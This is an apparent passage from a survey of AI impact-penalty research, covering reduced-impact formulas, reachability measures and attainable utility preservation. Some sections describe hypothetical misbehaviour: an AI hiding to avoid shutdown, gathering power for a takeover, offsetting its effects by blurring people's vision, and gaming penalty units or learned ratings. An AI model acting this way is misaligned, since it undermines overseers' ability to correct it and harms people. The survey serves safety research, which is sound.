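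Klassen and colleagues tested this on a truck that has to cross a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. The truck can clean up to three squares. A beaver and a raccoon live on the grid and can't enter oily squares, and between them they have three places they might want to reach. A plan that ignored side effects changed 17 facts and cut the animals off from all three places. The plan with the fewest changed facts changed 13 and took 20 seconds to compute instead of half a second. It still cut the animals off from all three places, because an oily square counts the same whether or not an animal needs to cross it.

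When the planner instead tried to keep the animals' goals reachable, its plan blocked only one goal. In another problem, adapted from a standard planning puzzle, the plan with the fewest changes altered two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the careless plan left reachable. *Towards a New Impact Measure* also uses goals instead of features, on the grounds that "Impact isn't about a list of variables".

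A planner can count only the changes that its vocabulary can express. If no statement in the model concerns the vase, the planner doesn't count breaking it as a change. The raincoat example showed the same dependence on framing, since the raincoat became a goal under one description but not under another. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this dependence to matter more as programs learn their models from data. People who write a model by hand usually write the goal at the same time, so they know which facts the model contains. With a learned model, the person setting the goal may not know that the model has a fact about vases, or how small an object must be to count as "small". But a learned model may also have a much larger vocabulary, which would let a planner detect side effects that its user never thought of.

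### When every action has the maximum impact

Adding features to the list can make the penalty useless if the list becomes too detailed. Suppose the penalty is the number of variables in the universe that an action influences. Arbital points out that every action has some minute influence on everything in its future, so every action incurs the same maximum penalty, M. Subtracting βM from every option leaves their order unchanged, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. If only the null action has no penalty, the agent either does nothing or takes the same action it would have taken without the penalty.

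Measuring the size of each change doesn't fully solve this, because small differences in a chaotic system soon become large ones. A robot that crosses a garden moves some air, and the weather a year later is different from what it would have been. In Arbital's example, the AI has already disturbed the weather as much as anything can, so deliberately causing a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning would add nothing to the measured change. The AI might also build a weather-control system so that its later actions stop disturbing the weather.

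Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents in chaotic surroundings. A large β stops the agent from acting, and a small one lets it cause real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish that damage from the general disturbance. They add that this matters most when the surroundings are sensitive to ordinary actions, such as moving. An agent loses little if the penalty only stops it from firing a weapon.

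The problem may not appear until the AI becomes more capable. During training, it might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would work as intended. If it later learns enough physics to recognise that every action affects everything, all actions will receive much the same penalty, and by then the AI may be too clever for anyone to shut down. Keeping it ignorant is a poor solution, because it has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid the bad ones.

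A penalty can also be too large in unlikely cases. An Arbital article describes a proposed penalty that Yudkowsky saw on a whiteboard, a fraction X/Y where Y could get very close to zero, making the penalty enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, which could easily outweigh the reward for any normal task. The agent would then put all its effort into making these unlikely cases slightly less likely.

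### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid the problem of chaos by comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* introduced their paper as a write-up of the early discussions of reduced impact.

In their set-up, a signal has to pass along a wire to switch the AI on, and there is a tiny chance that it gets lost. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if any given future is about as likely under X as under ¬X. The AI also sits in a sealed box, which is there to stop people from reacting to the mere sight of a running AI, not to contain it.

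Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this he votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it as a large impact, because any number of small things could have swung such a close election. The AI also couldn't have known beforehand how apricots would affect his vote.

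A simpler case shows why probabilities help. If someone tosses a thousand coins, and a hurricane forms when the number of heads is odd, then turning over any one coin always changes whether there is a hurricane. But for an agent that hasn't seen the other coins, the chance of a hurricane is 50% before and after turning one over, so the action has no foreseeable impact.

The next step is to group together futures that differ only in trivial ways, such as the exact position of the president's atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with a huge set of measurements, which they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, how fast Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V*_w is the full list of measurements in a possible world w, the penalty is

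*R* = max_w |*P*(*V*_w | X) − *P*(*V*_w | ¬X)|

where *P*(*V*_w | X) is the probability of getting exactly that list if the AI is on. The AI then maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the reward for its task and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on *u* that is fairly easy to get close to, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous reward.

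The AI only estimates the measurements, so nobody has to take them. They don't need perfect definitions either. For example, the closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where that wire carries noise. But the list must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on. This rules out the AI's own electricity use, though perhaps not that of a whole county.

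The measurements are meant to ensure that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them and incurring a penalty, so they don't have to cover everything people care about. The penalty has to apply before the AI makes sweeping changes, because once it controlled the world, it could set the measurements to any values it liked.

The formula doesn't quite achieve this. Suppose the only two measurements are whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher. If each is an independent coin toss when the AI is off, the four combinations have a probability of 0.25 each. An AI that rigs the exchange to close higher 90% of the time raises two of them to 0.45 and lowers the other two to 0.05, so *R* is 0.2. If we add twenty more independent coin-toss measurements, each combination splits into about a million, and *R* falls to about 0.0000002,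 although the exchange is just as rigged.

With this formula, adding measurements makes the penalty for rigging one market almost vanish, although Armstrong and Levinstein expected extra measurements to tighten the AI's constraints. The formula would still catch an AI that fixed every measurement at once, because one combination would then have a probability close to 1. A simple repair is to add up the differences over all the combinations and halve the total, which gives 0.4 in the example however many independent measurements there are. This could be one of the "softer" versions of the formula that Armstrong and Levinstein allow for.

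Lindner and colleagues considered the use of probabilities promising, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned it into a working penalty.

### Harm that the agent did not foresee

A penalty based on probabilities counts only the effects that the agent can foresee. Arbital objects that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it, and asks whether the agent may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

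Whether a penalty detects a harm depends on the features it measures. Suppose a poison will kill ten people in a city of a million, and the AI doesn't know which ten. Each person's chance of dying rises by only one in 100,000, so if each resident is a separate feature and the penalty is based on the largest difference in any feature, the poison will barely affect it. The penalty would be clearly larger if one feature were the number of deaths in the city. Grouping measurements is therefore necessary for detecting some harms as well as for ignoring trivial changes.

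No grouping helps if the agent doesn't foresee the deaths. An agent that never works out where a waste pipe leads incurs no penalty for what comes out of it. People also make allowances for honest mistakes, but they blame those who should have checked. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent should have checked.

### Could anyone tell that the AI had been on?

Armstrong and Levinstein's other main proposal, which needs no list of measurements, counts an AI's impact as low if later observers couldn't tell whether it had been switched on. For comparison, suppose nothing in the world today would help anyone decide whether a certain person lived in London in the 19th century. If that person did exist, their impact is now indistinguishable from noise.

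To make this precise, let *g* be a description of the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on, and let *k* be what was known before the signal was sent. *P* is the judgement of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The AI can't calculate *P*, so it uses its own estimate of what the ideal reasoner would conclude, written 𝔼′. The penalty is

*R* = 𝔼′(|*P*(*g* | X, *k*) − *P*(*g* | ¬X, *k*)|)

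and it should be 0. The trouble is that an ideal reasoner with access to every particle might always detect the AI, however little it did. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest giving the reasoner a random fraction, ρ, of all the data about that later time. They look for the smallest ρ at which the data are expected to be more than ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. An AI that rebuilt the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would give it away. If it had made only a few paperclips, the reasoner might need nearly all the data.

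The penalty as written in the paper is ρ, which increases as the AI becomes harder to detect. It should decrease instead, and replacing ρ with 1 − ρ would fix this.

Even with the corrected sign, this formula measures how much evidence the AI leaves behind, not how much its effects matter. One extra death is a small part of all the data in the world and provides little evidence that an AI was running, while a harmless but unusual pattern repeated on every beach would be strong evidence of one.

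### Planets and people

Naiff and Goel quote a 2021 example from Armstrong that rules out one natural way to ignore trivial changes, which is to count only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets. In the example, an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The Earth has roughly ten trillion times the mass of all the people on it, so if impact means the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone is trivial by comparison.

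Restricting the penalty to foreseeable effects doesn't help, because the AI can predict the orbits. The designer has to give human lives more weight than orbits, and the only reason to do so is that people care more about human lives. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* gives the example of a robot that can see the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

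The central objection to minimal-change rules is that it may be impossible to distinguish large changes from small ones without first specifying what people value. The approach appealed to people because it seemed to avoid having to do that. Krakovna raised the same doubt on AXRP and credited it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. She also mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which the agent has to know something about people's preferences regarding a bucket of water.

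Armstrong and Levinstein have a proposal that goes some way towards meeting the objection. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which is one possible account of what makes a future good. The AI has low impact if learning that it was on would make little difference to how good the future looks on any of these accounts:

*R* = max |𝔼(*u*′ | S, X) − 𝔼(*u*′ | S, ¬X)|

The maximum is over every *u*′ in 𝒰 and every selection S from a large set of other facts about the world. If no function in 𝒰 concerns orbits a billion years from now, the shift in the orbits adds no penalty, while killing everyone adds a large one. The designer doesn't have to know which function is correct, but someone or something has to choose 𝒰. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could pick functions that probably cover everything people might care about. This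 still requires substantial knowledge of human values, but less than a complete theory of them would.

### Good side effects

The formula with many utility functions measures the size of each difference but not its direction, so it penalizes making the world much better as heavily as making it much worse. Most impact penalties do the same. Lindner and colleagues argue that this can lead an agent to choose the more harmful of two options.

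In one thought experiment, an AI runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for its rate of production, minus a penalty proportional to the mass of waste the plant releases. Two reactions produce the same amount of the chemical, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases five tonnes of oxygen. The AI chooses the poison because it has less mass. Changing the weight of the penalty can't correct this, because a high enough weight makes the AI leave the plant idle, and at any lower weight it still prefers the poison.

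In another version, the AI discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. It ought to do so, but the penalty discourages it. This is less troubling than the poison case, where the penalty itself makes the poison the better choice. Here the world only misses a benefit that nobody was expecting. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be rare, and a designer might reasonably give them up in exchange for safety.

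### Pink cars

Arbital's main example concerns the consequences of the task itself. Someone tells a powerful AI to paint all cars pink with as little other effect as possible. Many car owners will be shocked and wonder what happened, and the AI should allow this. But if it uses paint made of microscopic machines that copy themselves, it should prevent the machines from continuing to copy themselves after they have covered the cars.

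People noticing the colour and the paint spreading are both further effects of the cars being pink. If the penalty covers all such effects, the AI has a reason to blur people's vision so that they don't notice the colour, which is a form of offsetting. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the finished task, the AI has no reason to stop the paint from spreading. People are fine with one effect and not the other, but a designer who could write down that distinction would be specifying which effects are bad, which penalizing impact was meant to avoid.

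Arbital considers whether an agent could allow the typical consequences of a task and avoid unusual ones, a distinction that doesn't mention values. Nearly every way of painting cars pink leads people to notice, while very few ways lead to paint that replicates. One difficulty is how to count "ways of painting a car". Another is that typical consequences can be bad. Someone who tells the AI to shut down a nuclear power station wants it to take special care to prevent a leak, not to release as much radioactivity as a typical shutdown would.

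Armstrong and Levinstein approach the problem from the other side. Designers can't list the bad effects, but they often have a clear idea of the good one they want, so they can exempt it by name. If the AI's job is to send a message O, the penalty can compare worlds in which the same message was sent:

*R* = max_w |*P*(*V*_w | X, O) − *P*(*V*_w | ¬X, O)|

If the AI is off, a random message generator sends a message in its place, so every message is possible whether the AI is on or off. The AI is then not penalized for the effects of its message, even though the message may be dangerous, but it is still penalized for anything else it does.

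To limit that danger, they suggest exempting a result instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a stock is picked at random instead. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The AI has to make the world in which its advice succeeded resemble the world in which a random pick succeeded. The random pick had a one in a thousand chance, so that world is lucky but not bizarre. The AI can make the good result more likely, but the exemption does not cover taking over the stock exchange to bring it about.

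They also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that have to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate changes nothing. Both give the right coordinate, and together they deflect the asteroid. The arrangement breaks down if either finds out that the other is running. In a comment on Armstrong's post about the paper, Vanessa Kosoy added that the arrangement is safe only if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, it might find an unintended way for a "correct" coordinate to influence the world.

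These exemptions work when the desired effect can be contained in a message or an announcement. They don't work for the pink cars, because painting the cars causes both the good and the bad consequences, and both spread through the same world.

### Learning what matters from the state of the world

If the penalty needs some knowledge of what people value, it matters how easily an agent can get that knowledge. Lindner and colleagues describe a method, published by Shah and colleagues in 2019, for inferring which parts of the world people care about from its present state, based on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

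Suppose, for example, that the vase stands in a busy corridor, and that a person who didn't care about it would have a 1% chance of breaking it each day. The chance that it would still be whole after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. If the person does care, suppose it would certainly be whole. An agent that began with even odds and finds the vase intact after a year should be about 97.5% confident that the person cares about it, even if nobody has mentioned it.

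The same reasoning gives no information about things that would have survived anyway. An iron safe in the corridor would be intact whether or not anyone valued it, and a vase delivered this morning hasn't been there long enough for its survival to be evidence that people value it. People also put up with things they dislike, such as a stain they can't remove, and an agent that overestimated their ability to remove it might conclude that they wanted it. In a table of methods, Saisubramanian and colleagues class this one as suited to side effects that are irreversible, frequent, predictable and observable by the agent. A broken vase in a corridor meets that description, but self-replicating paint does not, because the world contains no record of people avoiding it.

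### Learning from what people say

People can also tell the agent directly which changes they mind. Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on human ratings of how much impact various actions have. They expect this to be easier than teaching it everything people value, partly because people agree more about impact. The model also has to be accurate only about low-impact actions, since those are the ones the agent should take. For other actions, a rough estimate is enough if it leads the agent to avoid them. The model can also use stand-ins for what people care about. Few people value the moon for its own sake, but an agent that treats the moon's disappearance as a huge impact will avoid the many harms that would follow from it.

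Naiff and Goel recommend doing this training late, when the AI already has a good model of the world, because a concept of impact can stop working when the beliefs behind it change. A person who loses their faith, for example, may stop seeing private blasphemy as a grave act. A separate model that judges impact, added at the end, would go through fewer such changes. But they also warn that the AI may learn to exploit errors in what is learned from the ratings.

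Saisubramanian and colleagues tried a more limited use of feedback. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty for them from people's reactions. The designer sets how much worse the agent may do at its main task to avoid side effects, instead of setting a weight β. For example, a car might take a route up to two minutes longer to avoid splashing pedestrians. This limit is easier to judge than an abstract weight, but the agent still prioritizes its task, so Saisubramanian and colleagues don't recommend the method where side effects are dangerous.

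They acknowledge that feedback in general takes people's time, may be biased, and may arrive after the damage is done. The agent may also describe the world in terms that people don't recognise, in which case it can't ask them a question they would understand.

### Asking about large effects

An agent needs less feedback if it asks only when the answer matters. Klassen and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks its user which features it may safely change. This works only for features in the agent's description of the world. Klassen and colleagues also mention a planner that produces several different plans and lets the user pick one. A user who knows that one plan's route passes a vase can pick another plan, even if the planner doesn't represent vases, though comparing whole plans takes more effort than answering a question.

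Arbital and Lindner et al. both suggest using an impact measure to choose which questions the AI asks. The penalty would alert operators to large effects instead of forbidding them. For the pink cars, the AI would list the expected effects of its plan in order of size. "The owners notice" and "the paint goes on copying itself" might both appear near the top, and a person could approve the first and reject the second in a few seconds. In the chemical plant, an operator who saw "one tonne of poison" could ask for the reaction that makes oxygen. Lindner et al. think this would be especially useful when the task reward and the penalty conflict.

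A measure used in this way doesn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones, which seemed to require human values. It can also produce a fair number of false alarms and still be useful, but it must not omit a serious effect or rank it so low that the operators miss it. If the AI ranked effects by the mass they displace, the operators would read about planetary orbits first and might never reach the entry about the deaths.

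## Measuring change by what can still be achieved

An unweighted count of changed features treats a moved box and a broken vase alike, even though a robot can push the box back but can't repair the vase. Several measures proposed since 2018 account for this difference by comparing what an agent could still do from the actual state with what it could have done from the baseline.

This also gives minimal change a purpose, which is to keep the agent able to carry out its next instruction. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game, in which designers write a reward, watch the agent act on it, notice mistakes and write a better one. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, correcting its instructions won't help with any job that needs the machine.

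### Can the agent get back?

The basic quantity is reachability, which measures how easily an agent in state *x* can get to state *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max_π 𝔼[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from *x* to *y* under the policy π, 𝔼 is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum picks the best policy. If γᵣ is 0.9 and the trip takes two steps, the reachability *R* is 0.81. It is 0 if no policy can reach *y* and 1 if the agent is already there. If γᵣ is 1, the length of the trip doesn't matter, and *R* is the probability of ever arriving.

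Unreachability is the simplest measure built on this:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*)

Unreachability is large when the agent can't easily get from the current state *s* to the baseline state *b*. Suppose a robot moves freely between two cells and can break a vase from either. There are four states, since the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is whole or broken. The baseline is the starting state, with the robot on the left and the vase whole. If the discount factor γᵣ is 1, unreachability is 0 after the robot moves to the right, because it can come back, and 1 after it breaks the vase.

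*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar test for software agents. An action has a side effect if it leaves a listed outside system, such as a ledger or a database, in a different state than the null action would, and the agent can't freely undo the change by itself within the time and cost specified in a contract. Examples include payments and emails, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't count as a side effect.

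Unreachability stops rising after one irreversible step, so a robot that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred more. Some tasks require an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg the same as setting the kitchen on fire. Barnett (*Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, 2019) adds that in a complex environment every action is irreversible in some sense. Every action then incurs the maximum penalty, as it does when the designer counts every variable the agent influences.

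### Counting the states that are lost

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to solve this problem. It takes every state the world could be in and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|𝒮|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

𝒮 is the set of all states, |𝒮| is their number, and the sum runs over every state *x* in 𝒮. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach contributes nothing.

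In one test case, a box is in the robot's way. If the robot pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. If it pushes the box down, the box is permanently stuck in a corner. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, but relative reachability is higher for the corner because the robot can no longer reach any state where the box is out of the corner.

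The vase example gives exact numbers when γᵣ is 1. A second vase raises the number of states to eight, because each of the four combinations of whole and broken vases can occur with the robot in either cell.

| What the robot does | States reachable from the baseline | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the other cell (one vase) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
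| Breaks the only vase | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks one of two vases | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks both vases | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but each further vase adds less to the penalty than most owners would want. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the third vase adds 0.125 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. A robot that has broken nine vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the tenth.

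The measure also depends on how many arrangements an object can be in, regardless of the object's value. Ruining a painting fixed to the wall removes half of the reachable states. Wrecking a toy car that could have stood in any of ten places removes ten of every eleven, so it receives a larger penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps one learned from human feedback. That would correct the painting's low penalty, but it requires people to tell the agent what they care about.

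It matters which states are lost, as well as how many. Suppose that in the two-vase room a visitor would have broken vase A by now, but because of something the robot did, vase B is broken and A is whole. Four of the eight states are reachable in each case, but two of the four that would have been reachable no longer are, so relative reachability is 0.25. A measure of how much the agent can do overall would miss this. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about empowerment, which measures in information-theoretic terms how much control an agent has over future states. If the robot replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same.

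With γᵣ below 1, reversible actions incur a penalty too. At 0.9, the reachabilities of the four states in the one-vase room are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 from the start. After the vase breaks, they are 0, 0, 1 and 0.9. The first two states lose 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9 ÷ 4 = 0.475. Moving to the other cell gives a penalty of 0.0475, a tenth as much. The discount accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for other resources, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. A state one step away can still take a lot of resources to reach.

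### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how an agent's actions change its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The designer supplies these goals only for this measurement, and the agent doesn't pursue them. They can be any goals that a reward function can express, not just reaching a particular state.

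Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the largest discounted total that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best for that goal. Let ∅ be the null action. The penalty adds up the changes over all the auxiliary goals:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β × *P*(*s*, *a*) / *C*(*s*), where *C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

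The comparison with ∅ uses the stepwise baseline. Dividing by *C* removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 leaves the goals the same but makes both *P* and *C* a hundred times larger, so their ratio doesn't change. *C* also gives β a rough meaning, because an action that makes every auxiliary goal worthless receives a penalty of β. If completing a task earns a reward of 1 but leaves the agent unable to do anything afterwards, the agent won't complete it when β is above 1.

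The designer can instead divide an action's penalty by the penalty for some mild action. Barnett describes Turner's tentative proposal, in which a device makes one paperclip when the agent signals it, and the impact of making that paperclip is the unit. Since the agent could gain by inflating the unit, any action it expects to have that effect incurs a fixed penalty of 1.01.

### Why gains count as well as losses

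Because the AUP formula takes absolute values, it penalizes becoming better at an auxiliary goal as much as becoming worse at it. Suppose an action raises the attainability of "stay switched on" from 0.6 to 0.9. A measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0, while AUP gives 0.3 before scaling, or 0.5 after scaling if this is the only auxiliary goal.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses so that designers can still correct the agent, though they admit this looks odd at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at what its designers really want. Suppose a robot predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing, and it could avoid this by hiding in the factory. Hiding makes every auxiliary goal more attainable than it would be after a shutdown, so a measure that counts only losses wouldn't penalize it, but AUP penalizes it heavily. AUP also penalizes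 the robot for switching itself off when nobody was going to, because that would be a loss. It should therefore produce a robot that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it.

Turner extended this argument to power in general. On AXRP, he defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent that acquires them raises nearly every *Q*ᵢ and incurs a large penalty. In a comment under Barnett's post, he wrote that AUP is about an agent that achieves its goal without acting to gain or lose power. His example was an agent that makes paperclips and incurs a penalty for becoming more or less able to make them. This design needs no goals other than making paperclips.

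Ordinary useful work also increases what an agent can do. In the one-vase room with γᵣ at 0.9, moving to the other cell incurs a penalty of 0.095 if gains count, twice as much as before, because the move brings the robot closer to half of the states. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes. A robot that repairs a lift makes many of its other jobs in the building easier, and the penalty has no way to separate this from collecting tools for a takeover.

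Turner had become less hopeful by the time of the interview. He still thought that limiting a very capable agent's power mattered more than saving vases, but he was inclined to doubt that adding a penalty to the agent's objective could do this cleanly.

### One formula for both measures

Relative reachability and AUP have the same structure, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

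*d*(*s*; *b*) = Σₓ *w*ₓ × *f*(*V*ₓ(*b*) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

Each *x* is a source of value, *V*ₓ(*s*) is how much of it the agent can attain from *s*, *w*ₓ is a weight, and *f* turns each difference into a penalty.

| Choice | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value *x* | every state | the auxiliary goals |
| *V*ₓ(*s*) | the reachability of *x* from *s* | the best discounted total for goal *x* from *s* |
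| *w*ₓ | 1 ÷ the number of states | 1 ÷ the number of goals |
| *f*(*z*) | max(*z*, 0), so only losses count | the size of *z*, so gains count too |

Naiff and Goel write AUP in the same form but put Turner's scaling term into the weights. The choice of *f* doesn't depend on the other choices, so a designer can use relative reachability and count gains, or use auxiliary goals and count only losses. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about one entry in the table. The two sets of sources are the same if each state has one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching it and the agent can't collect the same reward twice.

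### Why random goals might be enough

AUP doesn't need a goal for every state, but someone has to supply the goals. Turner and colleagues generated them at random. Each goal assigned every state a reward between 0 and 1, with no information about vases or anything else that people value.

They expected this to work because the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do another. Someone out hiking would take longer to get to the airport, although hiking and flying have little to do with each other. An action that interferes with many unrelated goals will probably also interfere with the goal the designers should have written.

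The one-vase room shows how random goals can protect a vase. Suppose the robot is patient, so its success at each goal depends on the best state it can reach and stay in. Under a random goal, each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so for half of all random goals the best state has a whole vase. Breaking the vase makes the robot worse at those goals. The chance that none of five random goals is best met with a whole vase is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Turner and colleagues found that five goals were enough in their small test worlds.

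If the robot could reach every state before it acted, the share of random goals that lose their best state equals the undiscounted relative reachability, which is 0.5 for one vase and 0.75 for two. A few random goals therefore give a rough estimate of the full calculation, but they can miss uncommon effects. For example, an action that makes one state in a thousand unreachable takes away the best state of only about one random goal in a thousand.

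Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the paper in 2019, he had no formal explanation of why random goals worked. He and four co-authors looked for one in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Roughly, when an agent has to choose between two separate sets of outcomes, the larger set contains the best outcome for most goals. An action that closes off many outcomes is therefore bad for most goals, including most random ones. There are exceptions. If someone can already teleport to every place on Earth but one, spending a step to upgrade the teleporter gives them slightly more power but is worthwhile for hardly any destination.

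### Goals that track nothing people care about

On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised an objection about how the random goals describe the world. People care about the temperature and pressure of the air in a room, not the position of each molecule. A random goal defined over molecules might reward one particular arrangement. The robot can't steer the molecules into that arrangement whether the vase is whole or broken, so breaking the vase barely changes the penalty.

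Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task's reward, which would probably already describe the world in terms of objects. In later work, he and his co-authors trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. He said this one goal was enough even in fairly large environments.

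Filan asked whether the designer still has to supply the right level of description, and Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as stopping a robot from breaking things. AUP requires less from the designer than a feature list does, because the designer needs a suitable vocabulary but doesn't have to decide how bad each change is. However, the vase is still unprotected if every auxiliary goal is about moving boxes.

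Designers can also choose the goals deliberately. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with the factory's machines, before giving it a more ambitious job. The *Q*ᵢ would come from what the robot learned about the earlier tasks, and it would incur a penalty for any action that made those tasks harder or easier. Designers would not have to list separate penalties for breaking vases, spilling paint and damaging machines.

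### Whose abilities does the penalty protect?

When the robot breaks a vase, the owner loses the use of the vase, but relative reachability and AUP measure what the robot has lost. When Filan asked about this mismatch, Turner said that much of the reason was convenience, because designers know which actions a robot can take and nobody knows how to write down everything a person can do. He also argued that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want.

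The condition about correction is essential. In a comment on Barnett's post, Turner pointed out that a thief who steals a television could easily return it, but the owner may not be able to make the thief do so.

The penalty measures changes in what the agent itself can do, so it can also miss harm to people whose abilities are different. Suppose a robot that can climb stairs leaves a crate on a wheelchair ramp. The robot can remove the crate in one step, so its own options hardly change, but someone in a wheelchair can't get into the building. For the same reason, the penalty may not cover a subagent, a separate system that the agent builds and that then acts on its own.

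*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-tasks method, and proposes protecting the futures of those the agent affects. It treats this protection as a constraint that comes before other objectives, so a high reward can't outweigh it. The planner that kept the beaver's and the raccoon's destinations reachable did something similar, but it worked from a short list of destinations. For people, the designer would need a model of what they can do and where they might want to go.

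Another approach measures results instead of abilities. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty of β times the rate at which an action causes harm compared with a reference action. For instance, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would. This penalty depends on what happens to the patient, whereas AUP's depends on the agent's own options. But the designer first has to define a good outcome, and measuring options was attractive partly because it avoided this.

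### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a penalty from the idea that an agent will probably get another task in the same place. If it breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. The agent receives an extra reward for being able to do whatever comes next:

*A*(*s*) = β × *D*(*s*) × Σᵢ *F*(i) × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

Future task i is to reach a particular state, *F*(i) is the probability that this will be the next task, which is the same for every state, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the reachability of that state from *s*. *D* is 1 if the current task has ended and otherwise 1 − γ, the assumed chance that the task ends at this step. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes a plain reward for reversibility.

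In this form, the reward encourages interference. The paper's simplest example has two states and fits the sushi restaurant, where the sushi is either uneaten or eaten. The agent can still reach both states later if it keeps the sushi uneaten, but only one if it lets the customer eat it. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains by taking the sushi away unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to need eaten sushi as uneaten sushi.

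To prevent this, they compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the whole of the current task. Both then set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent receives its reward only once both have arrived. If Nᵢ(*s*) and Nᵢ(*b*) are the numbers of steps they need, *V*ᵢ(*s*) in the formula becomes

*V*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) = 𝔼[γ^max(Nᵢ(*s*), Nᵢ(*b*))]

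In the restaurant, the second agent starts after the customer has eaten, so it can never reach the state with uneaten sushi. The real agent therefore gets no reward for saving the sushi. The rule still protects the vase, because the second agent did nothing and its vase is unbroken.

A short proof shows that no interference incentive remains if nothing in the environment is random. The larger of the two step counts is never smaller than the second agent's, so the real agent can delay the reward but can't bring it forward. If it follows the default policy, it is always in the same state as the second agent and causes no delay, so no other policy can collect more of the extra reward. The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events, which Krakovna and colleagues left for future work.

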